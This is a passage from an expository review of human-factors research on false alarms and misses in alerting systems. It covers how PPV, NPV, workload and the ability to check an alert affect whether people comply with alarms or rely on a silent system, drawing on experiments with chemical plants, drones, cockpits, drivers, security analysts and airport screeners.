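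Manzey and colleagues draw two conclusions for systems whose alarms people can't check. If the PPV is above 0.5, they would automate the response, since operators answer nearly every alarm anyway. If it is lower and a miss would be disastrous, they would require operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines already do for the system that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft. The first recommendation relies heavily on an experiment in which answering took one click. They acknowledge that real responses usually take much more work, so the experiment may overstate how readily people comply at high PPVs. The equal penalties for both kinds of error may also have led students to ignore more alarms at moderate PPVs than a plant operator would.

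### Workload and urgency

If people ignore alarms partly to save time for other work, they should ignore more when they have more to do. *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload* (Bliss and Dunn, 2000) examined this in an experiment described by Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*. Participants performed a demanding task three times, at increasing levels of difficulty, while answering alarms of varying reliability. One group received few alarms, another a moderate number and a third many. People responded to alarms less well when the main task was harder and when alarms came more often.

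Only the first of these results fits the idea that busy people stop responding to doubtful alarms to protect their main task, because the number of alarms alone may explain the second. Manzey and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect itself. In their own fourth experiment, adding a third task made some students ignore alarms they could have checked.

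A few participants in Bliss and Dunn's experiment answered every alarm, and one answered none. They said this was the most effective way to keep their attention on the main task. A fixed rule saves people from deciding about each alarm, which may be worth more to a busy person than a few extra correct decisions.

The urgency of an alarm also affects how people respond, but apparently not very much. Bliss's experiment with the 138 students used alarms at three levels of urgency, signalled by green, yellow and red lights paired with low-, medium- and high-urgency sounds from civilian aircraft cockpits. Bliss reports that urgency and the difficulty of the main task both had statistically significant but modest effects on how often, how quickly and how accurately the students responded. Most students still matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true.

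### How many false alarms it takes

In the experiments described so far, people could judge a system from dozens of alarms, but a driver may get only one or two before the warning that matters. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, studied an in-car warning that tells drivers to make way for an ambulance or police car approaching from behind. The system predicts the emergency vehicle's route, so a driver gets a false alarm if the vehicle turns onto another road. Unlike the students at the chemical plant, drivers can check the alarm themselves by looking in the mirror.

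The study put 110 people in a driving simulator for half an hour on a busy three-lane motorway. Some drivers received three warnings of emergency vehicles, each true or false, and a control group met emergency vehicles without any warning. The researchers timed how long each driver took to move over after an emergency vehicle came into view. At the third event, drivers who had received only true warnings took 14.2 seconds on average, compared with 18.3 seconds for those who had received at least one false warning.

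Drivers who had experienced one false alarm took 17.6 seconds, and drivers who had experienced two took 19.8. This is only weak evidence that one false alarm does as much harm as two, because drivers were slower after the second and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

The main comparison also has a problem, because lack of practice could explain the whole difference. All drivers, including those without warnings, got faster each time they met an emergency vehicle, and drivers with false alarms had less practice because no vehicle came after a false warning. Drivers with only true warnings took 21.8 seconds to move over for their first vehicle, 17.0 for their second and 14.2 for their third. Drivers with one false alarm were meeting their second vehicle, so for most purposes their 17.6 seconds should be compared with the 17.0, which is almost the same. Drivers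 with two false alarms were meeting their first, and they moved over sooner than drivers with only true warnings had for theirs.

The 2026 follow-up by Weibull and colleagues largely avoids this problem. Each of 80 drivers received two true warnings and one false one, with the false warning coming first for half of them and second for the rest. Drivers whose only previous warning had been false delayed the first real emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers with no previous warning. Neither group had met an emergency vehicle before, so the single false alarm seems to have caused the difference.

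It didn't last. By the second real vehicle, when both groups had received one true and one false warning, the delays were 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false alarms probably matters more than their order, which would fit the laboratory results on PPV. Nobody had told these drivers about the warning system or how reliable it was, so a driver whose first warning was false had only seen the system be wrong, and one true warning would make it right half the time.

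Experiments with many more warnings don't necessarily show larger effects. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short clips of real dashcam footage and asked them to spot hazards that needed an immediate response, such as a car pulling out. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and a series of beeps warned of it in four out of five clips. The beeps were sometimes early or slightly late, but never false. They helped people say faster which side the hazard was on, by about 0.4 seconds when the warning came half a second ahead.

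In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and some of the beeps were false. For one group of drivers, 80% of the beeps were true. For another group, only 50% were, so a hazard was no more likely after a beep than without one. On clips with a hazard, neither group responded faster or more accurately with beeps than without them. The data were at least 12 times as likely if the beeps had no effect as if they had one.

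The result for the 80% group is surprising because the students at the chemical plant answered nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.7. But those students had no other information, while the drivers could watch the road and found about 93% of the hazards. The drivers had little to gain from a beep that came only when the hazard appeared. They did hear the beeps, since on clips without a hazard they answered sooner if there had been a beep. They may have ignored the warnings because they didn't need them, and Song and Wolfe note that beeps might help people who are distracted or have a harder task.

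They also suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session before they stop using a system. Their participants heard at least 20, while drivers in several simulator studies had eight or fewer and kept complying. But the chemical plant results do not fit a fixed limit below 20. At a PPV of 0.7, the detector raised about 18 false alarms per 100 containers, or about 55 over the training and the two main rounds, and the students were still answering nearly all of its alarms at the end. After the training, they were not told which alarms were false, but they knew how many to expect. If a limit exists, it must depend on how many true alarms come with the false ones and on what else people can see.

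How people respond may also depend on whether a false alarm makes sense to them. Song and Wolfe cite several driving studies that separate false alarms from "unnecessary" ones, for which the driver can see a plausible reason even though no danger follows. A collision warning on an empty road is false, while a warning about a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and then stops would be unnecessary. Unnecessary alarms reduced drivers' compliance less than false ones did.

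## What false alarms do to attention, and whether they are worse than misses

Alerting systems are silent most of the time, and much of their value lies in letting people do something else until an alert sounds. A nurse who answers every alarm but keeps glancing at the monitor in between benefits less than one who can finish writing up notes. Response rates and response times don't measure this loss. It matters to designers because lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and that change is less worthwhile if false alarms also make people watch a silent system.

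### Meyer's prediction

Meyer illustrated compliance and reliance with a cockpit system that warns of carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail. Compliance should depend only on the PPV, so a pilot who sees the warning has no reason to consider how often the system has missed ice. Past false alarms should likewise not matter to a pilot who sees no warning, because reliance should depend only on the NPV.

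False alarms lower the PPV, which should reduce compliance, and misses lower the NPV, which should reduce reliance. Each error also lowers the other measure, because an extra false alarm means one fewer correct rejection and an extra miss means one fewer hit. If the detectors in the flats gave 198 false alarms instead of 99, their PPV would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%, but their NPV would only fall from 99.89% to 99.87%. Extra misses have a larger effect on the PPV. If the detectors missed five of the ten fires instead of one, the PPV would fall from 8.3% to 4.8%, because fewer of the sirens would be for real fires. The effects are fully separate only when a system makes just one kind of error. If it never misses, its NPV is 100% however many false alarms it gives, and if it never gives a false alarm, its PPV is 100% however much it misses.

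The prediction is also about where people direct their attention. When a system is prone to false alarms, people are expected to be slow to turn to the problem after an alert, but not to check for problems while the system is silent. If the system is prone to misses instead, they are expected to turn to the problem as soon as an alert sounds, but also to monitor the underlying data during silence, which takes attention away from their other work.

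### Where drone pilots looked

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. Each pilot flew to a series of targets and reported on them, searched the ground for camouflaged objects along the way, and watched gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group had no help with the gauges, and another had an aid that sounded an alert at every failure and at no other time. The other two groups had faulty aids. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

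The gaze figures in the table come from quiet periods, and the others from failures that happened while the pilot was busy inspecting a target.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Share of gaze on the search window | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
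| Time to report the failure | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Most of this fits Meyer's prediction. Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures watched the gauges even more than pilots with no aid, but when an alert sounded, they looked as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid. Pilots whose aid tended to give false alarms took 16 seconds to look. They then seem to have spent about seven more seconds checking the gauges before reporting anything, since their reporting time rose by more than their delay in looking.

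Unexpectedly, when their aid was silent, pilots who got false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, and nearly as much as pilots with no aid, even though their aid missed only one failure in the whole session. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made these pilots distrust the aid in general. The extra looking took very little time away from the search window.

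The groups had only about ten pilots each, and several of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Pilots with no aid apparently took 19 seconds to look at a failure but only 11.5 seconds to report it, which is puzzling, though the two averages may cover different failures.

### Watching an aid that never misses

Three false alarms are too few to show much, and the aid that gave them had also missed a failure, which gave people some reason to watch the gauges. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) avoided both problems by using faulty aids that each made 32 errors, all of one kind. The technical report became a journal article in 2007.

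Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. At the start of each 30-second trial, the display showed a new ideal value and a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The participants had to work out the limits, read the needle, and press a key if it went outside them. The experimenters deliberately made the gauge task difficult. The needle left the range in half of the trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Each person did 20 practice trials and 80 that counted.

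Three of the four groups had an aid, a synthetic voice that spoke when it detected a failure. The experimenters told people whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. The two faulty aids made opposite kinds of error, and both were right in 60% of the trials. The last column of the table shows how well the participants, with their aid if they had one, told failures from normal readings.

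| Group | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | PPV | NPV | Time to report a failure | Participants' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 40 | 32 | 0 | 56% | 100% | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Miss-prone aid | 8 | 0 | 32 | 100% | 56% | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. The miss-prone aid rarely gave an alert, but when it did, people responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as people with the perfect aid.

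People with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than twice as long to report a failure as people who had only the gauge, and they were less accurate. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also agreed with 35% of the false ones, or about 11 out of 32.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by people's tracking error in each trial before the first failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so people who had it could safely ignore the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for people with the miss-prone aid. The technical report gives averages of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, but describes the perfect aid as an improvement, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Either way, both groups tracked much better than the people with the false-alarm-prone aid.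 False alarms had evidently drawn attention away from the tracking task even while the aid was silent, contrary to Meyer's prediction.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the false-alarm-prone aid interrupted people more. It gave 72 spoken alerts, compared with eight from the miss-prone aid, and a sudden voice pulls attention away from what a person is doing. But they measured tracking before the spoken alert in each trial, so interruptions could have hurt it only by carrying over from earlier trials. The perfect aid also gave five times as many alerts as the miss-prone aid, and people tracked better with it.

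Another possibility is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm is obvious as soon as someone checks the gauge, while a miss may pass unnoticed, so false alarms may do more to convince people that an aid is generally bad. This could well happen in ordinary workplaces, but in this experiment people with the miss-prone aid reported about 95% of the failures it missed, so they must have noticed nearly all of its errors.

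People may also have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because these participants were slower than everyone else. But they might have been slower still without preparing. The limits changed in every trial, and in nine trials out of ten an alert would come within 12 seconds and need checking, so working out the limits in advance would make sense even for someone who trusted the silence completely. If that is what happened, false alarms hurt the tracking task without making anyone doubt that silence meant safety, though the loss would be the same for the aid's designer.

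The experiment gives better evidence about the gauge task than about tracking. Each group had eight people, or seven after the researchers dropped one with very poor tracking, and the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids could be due to chance. So false alarms did more harm than misses to the gauge task, which the aid was supposed to help with, and at least comparable harm to tracking.

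### When both errors are equally easy to notice

Wiczorek and colleagues tested the prediction in a setting where neither interruptions nor the visibility of errors should have made a difference. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3. Before each image, the aid showed either a red cue, which predicted a 3, or a green cue, which predicted no 3. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right. Two groups had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%, and the other two had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%.

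The researchers measured how far each cue moved the students' own threshold for reporting a 3, compared with rounds without cues. A red cue made students more willing to report a 3, and the NPV did not significantly change this effect. A green cue made them less willing to report one when the PPV was 95%. When the PPV was 75%, green cues had no measurable effect, although nine out of ten were right. These students were disregarding the green cues because the aid's red cues were often wrong.

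The overall quality of the aids can't explain the asymmetry, because in both comparisons the worse aid had a d′ of 1.93 and the better one a d′ of 3.03. But each group had only 15 students, so the study could have missed a small effect of the NPV on compliance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm. If so, any doubt about the aid would make them more watchful.

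In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler report that the same asymmetry appeared in people's thresholds and response times but not in their subjective estimates. People seem to have distinguished the two kinds of cue when asked about them, but not when acting on them.

A more recent experiment comes closer to Meyer's prediction. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and made false alarms and misses equally easy to notice. People complied more with a miss-prone aid and relied more on a false-alarm-prone one. Trust fell by a similar amount with both.

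This result supports the idea that false alarms also lower reliance in other experiments because they are more noticeable than misses. But noticeability can't be the whole explanation, given how the students responded to the green cues. Comparing two faulty aids also can't show that false alarms had no effect on reliance, because the ranking would be the same if false alarms lowered it a little and misses lowered it a lot.

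The chemical plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues also showed no sign of spillover. At the three lowest PPVs, at least half of the red lights were false, but students left nearly all of the green lights alone. In a doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) came to a similar conclusion from an experiment in which 125 students did a tracking task and looked for threats in drone images. The students adjusted their responses to alarms according to the PPV and their responses to silence according to the NPV.

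These two experiments are a weaker test of spillover than they seem. Both changed the PPV by changing how often real trouble occurred, which moves the NPV in the opposite direction. In Schuler's experiment, the group with the lowest PPV, 18%, had the highest NPV, 96%. Those students had the most reason to distrust the aid because of its false alarms, but also the most reason to rely on its silence. If they relied on its silence more than the other groups did, the NPV must have affected them more than any spillover did, but some spillover could still have occurred. Isolating spillover requires changing the PPV while keeping the NPV fixed. Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues both did this, and both found spillover.

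Some evidence suggests that people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but this depends on how sensitivity is measured. Schuler describes a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which the share of alarms that people followed without checking fell by about 25% when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%. Their trust in silence fell by the same amount when the NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%. Per percentage point, people reacted four times as strongly to the drop in NPV. But the share of alarms that were wrong had tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong had risen 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. Relative to these increases, people were about equally sensitive to both kinds of error.

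Trust may also work differently for false alarms and misses. According to *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, false alarms reduced compliance partly by reducing trust, but the evidence was against misses affecting reliance through trust. That seems plausible, because someone who knows that an aid misses a third of all failures has a practical reason to watch the gauges, however much they trust it.

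### A cockpit task in which more false alarms helped

Dixon and colleagues compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses. A designer who lowers an alert's threshold usually makes a smaller change, accepting more false alarms to avoid some misses. Wickens and Colcombe tested this kind of change in their 2007 paper, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots did a tracking task that represented flying the plane while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An imperfect alert, either a voice or a coloured border around the display, warned them of these conflicts.

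In the first experiment, the alert gave ten false alarms and missed ten conflicts in every 80 encounters. In the second, it had a lower threshold and gave 16 false alarms and missed four conflicts. Pilots did better at both tasks when the alert had the lower threshold. Their average tracking error was 245 instead of 274, and their d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38 instead of 1.89.

The better tracking fits Meyer's account, because pilots whose alert seldom misses a conflict can spend less time watching the traffic. The improvement in detection is harder to explain, since the alert was only slightly more accurate in the second experiment. Wickens and Colcombe noticed that pilots with more false alarms sometimes responded about a second later, which gave a conflict more time to become obvious, but they don't think this fully explains the improvement. Each experiment also used a different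 group of 12 pilots, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups.

The change in threshold had little effect on the share of alerts that were correct (the PPV). The PPV was 78% in the first experiment, based on the counts for the simple two-state alert, and 70% in the second, according to Wickens and Colcombe. They warn against assuming that the benefit would continue at much lower thresholds, where the PPV may be well below 50% and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger.

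Lowering the alert threshold can help or hurt the competing task, because people watch less while the system is silent but have to deal with more alerts. Colcombe also studied alert thresholds in a doctoral dissertation and found that aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. The net effect may also depend on how the alert is delivered. In the cockpit experiments, lowering the threshold improved tracking more with visual alerts than with spoken ones, presumably because spoken alerts are harder to put off until a convenient moment.

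### How reliable an aid must be to beat no aid

People with the false-alarm-prone aid in Dixon's experiment would have done better without it. Several researchers have tried to determine how accurate an aid must be to be worth having. They usually measure its reliability, the share of all cases in which it is right, counting both hits and correct rejections.

The best-known figure is 70%, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), describes how Wickens and Dixon got it. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, the point between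 helping and hurting performance, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

A score of this kind depends on the number of participants as well as on how much the aid helped, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using effect sizes from 34 comparisons in 12 studies. Their fitted line showed zero benefit at 65% reliability, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. They found no dependable relationship between the benefit and the PPV.

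Even the 65% figure depends heavily on a few results. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, contained any comparisons in which people did worse with an aid. One was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without these two studies there would be no crossover, because every comparison in the other studies showed a benefit or no effect. Later papers still quote such a threshold. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* places it between 70% and 75%, and *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) associates a reliability of 67% with better performance.

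Reliability is also a poor measure for alerts about rare events. The smoke detectors in the flats are right in 900 cases out of 1,000, so their reliability is 90%, although 92% of their sirens are false. A detector with a dead battery would never sound, yet its reliability would be 99%. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they applied their threshold to the Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool's reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval, if they counted every pair of planes it had correctly ignored, and below 39%, the bottom of the interval, if they counted none of them.

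A single reliability figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Both faulty aids in Dixon's experiment were 60% reliable, but in the FAA analysis, the false-alarm-prone aid made performance worse by more than two standard deviations on both included measures. The miss-prone aid made performance worse by about one standard deviation on one measure and may have slightly improved it on the other.

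In a meta-analysis of 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once, Schuler analysed alerts and silences separately. Schuler examined when people stop checking, not when an aid improves performance. As the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) rose, people followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer of them, and the two trend lines crossed at a PPV of about 70%. The corresponding lines for silences crossed when about 60% of silences were correct (the NPV).

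Schuler takes these crossing points as the levels at which people switch from checking to blind trust. The data on checking come from only three studies for alarms and two for silence, so the points are very uncertain. They are also averages, so at a PPV of 70%, half of the people might check every alarm and the other half none, with nobody near the point of switching.

### What makes one error worse than the other

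False alarms do more harm when an alert takes effort to check. In Dixon's experiment, people had to do arithmetic to find out whether an alert was true, and they misjudged about a third of the false ones. In an earlier drone experiment that Dixon and colleagues describe, pilots only had to see whether a gauge was in its green or red zone, and there was no firm evidence that false alarms hurt their other tasks. In another of their examples, pilots had an imperfect aid for a difficult visual search instead of for the gauges, and false alarms disrupted their other tasks at least as much as misses did.

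The kind of error also matters more when people are busy. In quiet periods, the drone pilots in the eye-tracking study detected every failure, whichever aid they had, and they responded about as quickly with one faulty aid as with the other (3.0 and 3.4 seconds). While inspecting a target, they detected 42% of failures with the false-alarm-prone aid and 58% with the miss-prone one. A pilot with nothing urgent to do can check a doubtful alert straight away and watch the gauges for anything the aid misses.

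The harm from a miss depends on whether people can catch the problem without the alarm. The misses in Dixon's experiment seem mild because people found nearly all of the missed failures by watching the gauge, though this made their tracking worse. Sleeping residents can't watch for smoke, so if their detector misses a fire, they get no warning, which is far worse than any irritation from false alarms.

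The comparison depends most on how rare real problems are. Dixon and colleagues compared 32 false alarms with 32 misses, but designers can rarely trade one false alarm for one miss. In the example with 1,000 agent actions, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.25 prevented two misses and added 82 false alarms. Even if a single false alarm does far less harm than a single miss, the lower threshold could do more harm in total.

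When trouble is rare, people also have less reason to watch a silent system. In Dixon's experiment, the silence of the miss-prone aid was wrong 44% of the time, so people had to keep looking at the gauge. If the detectors in the flats missed half of all fires, their silence would still be right 99.4% of the time. Residents would hardly ever find a fire by walking round to check, and most would probably stop looking. For settings where trouble is rare, the laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how much attention misses take away from other work, as well as understating how many false alarms it takes to prevent one miss.

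## What changes when people can check an alert or see how likely it is

The students who ignored nearly every alarm at the simulated chemical plant could not find out which alarms were true. Many real operators can check, as when a nurse looks at the patient or an engineer reads the gauge that set off the alarm. They can answer an alert, ignore it, or check before deciding. Designers can also build alerts that show how likely the trouble is to be real.

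### When a check is worth making

A check takes time, and in return it prevents some wrong decisions. Suppose a check always reveals the truth. Without one, ignoring an alert costs, on average, the PPV times the cost of a miss, and answering it costs the share of false alerts times the cost of a false alarm. The sensible choice is whichever loss is smaller, so a check is worth making only if

cost of the check < the smaller of PPV × cost of a miss and (1 − PPV) × cost of a false alarm.

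If both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is largest at a PPV of 0.5 and shrinks as the PPV approaches 0 or 1. At 0.1 or 0.9, only one check in ten prevents an error. Manzey and colleagues therefore expected people to check most often at a PPV of 0.5 and rarely at 0.1 or 0.9.

### Three experiments with a check button

In their second experiment, 80 students ran the same plant with the same detector, 16 at each of the five PPVs, but this time with a "check" button. After picking the container from a list and waiting two seconds, a student saw an image of the heat inside it, which always showed whether the product was faulty. The whole check took about eight seconds, and the student couldn't order chemicals during that time.

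Students checked far more than expected. At a PPV of 0.1, no student ignored 90% or more of the alarms, whereas seven of 12 students had done so without the button. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. At 0.9, students more often answered directly, but only four or five of the 16 did so nearly every time.

The checks improved accuracy most when alarms were most often false. Students decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. The students at 0.9 would have done better, at 90%, by answering every alarm. Since a check always gave the right answer, they must have left some alarms unanswered, perhaps because a container moved on after five seconds if they did nothing.

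Students did less work on the other task when they could check alarms. Those whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less sent about 61 correct orders per round, compared with 75 in the experiment without a check button. At 1.5 points per order, they lost about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, only about four of the 42 alarms in a round were true, and catching those four instead of missing them was worth 16 points. Checking every alarm therefore roughly broke even or lost a few points. At a PPV of 0.3, about 14 alarms were true, and catching them was worth about 58 points.

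Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks at low PPVs "over-checking". This rough estimate, which compares different groups of students, supports that description at a PPV of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

Two more experiments made checking less attractive. One required students to check both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. The other added a third task, replacing the coolant in a series of tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order.

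| | Eight-second check | 14-second check | Check plus a third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Most common response at a PPV of 0.1 | Check | Check | Ignore |
| Most common response at a PPV of 0.7 | Check | Check | Answer directly |
| Students at a PPV of 0.1 who ignored most alarms | None ignored 90% or more | 1 of 12 ignored over 80% | 3 of 12 ignored over 90% |
| Correct orders per round | 61 | 59 | 50 |

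When checks took longer, students checked only slightly less often at all PPVs, and the drop was larger for green lights than for red ones. The longer checks may not have reduced their output much, though, since these students sent as many orders as students with the eight-second check had sent in their first round. A 14-second check takes longer than the ten seconds or so between containers, so the production line presumably paused.

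The check button had kept students from ignoring alarms, but when a third task gave them a better use for their time, some did ignore them, and the cry-wolf effect returned at a PPV of 0.1. Students with the third task were also more willing to trust a green light without checking it. When a check took eight seconds and there was no third task, students checked almost no green lights at an NPV of 0.98 but about 40% at 0.93. With the third task, they checked only about 9% at 0.93. The busier students' behavior was closer to what the cost comparison predicts.

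### Why people check unlikely alarms but accept likely ones

When 90% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.9), students often acted on them without checking, accepting a 10% risk of reworking a good container. When only 10% were correct, students could have ignored the alarms at the same 10% risk of missing a faulty container, but they nearly always checked. Either error lost them two points. The asymmetry was weaker with the third task, but students still checked more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7.

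Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students may have felt that a miss was worse, regardless of the points, because they were playing the role of chemical plant operators. People may also find it easier to forgive themselves for following a false alarm than for ignoring a correct one. This would resemble "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which other researchers have studied in goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

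Another possible explanation is that the students at 0.9 answered alarms directly because they couldn't check everything. They had more alarms, and at eight seconds each, checking every one would have taken them nearly ten minutes per round, compared with less than six for the students at 0.1. Most of the green lights at 0.9 were wrong, so these students had reason to check those too.

The number of alarms can't be the whole explanation, because Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar asymmetry when both kinds of signal were equally common and equally reliable. Their 72 students searched blurred grids for a 3, much as in the earlier experiment with red and green cues. A cue indicated "target" or "no target", and students could give up two points to look at a grid again. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right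 by more than 10 percentage points. In one group, the aid's PPV and NPV were both 0.8, yet students took more second looks after "no target" cues than after "target" cues.

Wiczorek and Meyer also varied how they described the task. Half of the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that gave red and green cues, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid that gave dark and light blue cues. The points were the same in both versions, but students re-checked more in the cancer version, and the increase was larger for cues that indicated no target.

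The story mattered most with an aid prone to false alarms (PPV 0.6, NPV 0.8). Of all the groups, students with this aid re-checked most in the cancer version and least in the tissue version. In the cancer version, they often re-checked both kinds of cue. The extra checks when the aid was silent look like the spillover from false alarms to reliance that other experiments found. But the differences between the aids in which cues people re-checked were not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence about perceived stakes than about spillover.

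If perceived stakes matter this much, experiments with equal penalties may underestimate how often people check alerts when a miss could kill someone, and overestimate how often they check alerts they regard as a formality.

### What false alarms cost people who check them

The check at the chemical plant always gave the right answer. Most real checks are less certain, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove before people behave as their students did. In computer security, for example, intrusion-detection systems raise alerts about possible attacks on a network, and as many as 99% of these alerts can be false. Analysts check each one to decide whether it needs further investigation, but their check can be wrong.

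*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) analyzed decisions by 51 people recruited at a university. Each judged 50 alerts about users who seemed to log in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. An attacker might have stolen the password, or the user might have connected through a virtual private network, which can make a login seem to come from somewhere else. Participants had a written guide to telling these cases apart, and either passed each alert to a senior analyst or dismissed it. In one group, 25 of the alerts were false (50%), and in the other, 43 were (86%). Nobody told participants these figures or whether their decisions were right.

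| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alerts that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alerts (median) | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The experiment found no significant difference between groups in how many true alerts people passed on. The group with more false alerts took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of passed-on alerts that were true) was 47 percentage points lower.

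Both groups made about the same share of correct decisions, so the second group's lower precision doesn't mean its members judged alerts less well. The reported averages imply that people passed on about 28% of the false alerts in the first group and 23% in the second. The second group had many more false alerts to judge and fewer true ones, so it passed on more false alerts relative to true ones. This is still a problem for the senior analyst, who receives about two false alerts for every true one.

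The second group also took longer to judge each alert, about 21 seconds compared with 16 in the first group. It may take longer to clear a harmless login than to spot a suspicious one. The paper suggests that people who saw few real attacks may also have been slow to learn what an attack looks like.

The finding on detection is weaker than it appears. The second group had only seven true alerts, so each miss lowered a person's score by 14 percentage points. The medians were similar, but the averages were 78% and 69%, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. The paper also discusses work by Sawyer and Hancock, who found that people detected fewer malicious emails when 99% of the emails were harmless.

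Participants in the intrusion experiment also had no other task, so they could give every alert their full attention, which people with other work often can't do.

Checking a false alarm can also distract people from a real threat of another kind. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of a cabin bag for bombs, guns and knives. A system that looked only for explosives drew a red frame around anything suspicious. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 false frames, so 60% of its alerts were correct.

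All screeners saw the same number of false frames. One group saw them only in harmless bags, another saw them only in bags that had a gun or knife somewhere outside the frame, and a third saw half of each. Since every group had false alarms, the experiment compares kinds of false alarm and doesn't show how much harm false alarms do overall.

The screeners found at least 90% of the bombs in every group, and they were much less likely to accept a false frame than a true one. But they found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when some of the frames pointed to the wrong part of a bag with a weapon in it. The results for guns, which are easier to see, were less clear. In the second group, half of the bags with knives had a misplaced frame, so if the loss occurred only in those bags, it was about 16 points there. But the third group did just as badly, although only a quarter of its bags with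 knives had a misplaced frame. Either the frames also affected how people searched other bags, or some of the difference is due to chance.

Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every bag with a frame for a further search, even if they think the frame is wrong, and still inspect the image for other weapons. This would stop screeners from clearing a bag after dismissing its frame, but staff would have to search every falsely framed bag.

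### How an alert with several levels works

An ordinary alert doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A smoke detector's siren sounds the same whether the reading is just above the threshold or ten times as high. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm to address this. It has several thresholds on the same scale of evidence, and each alert level shows how likely it is that the trouble is real.

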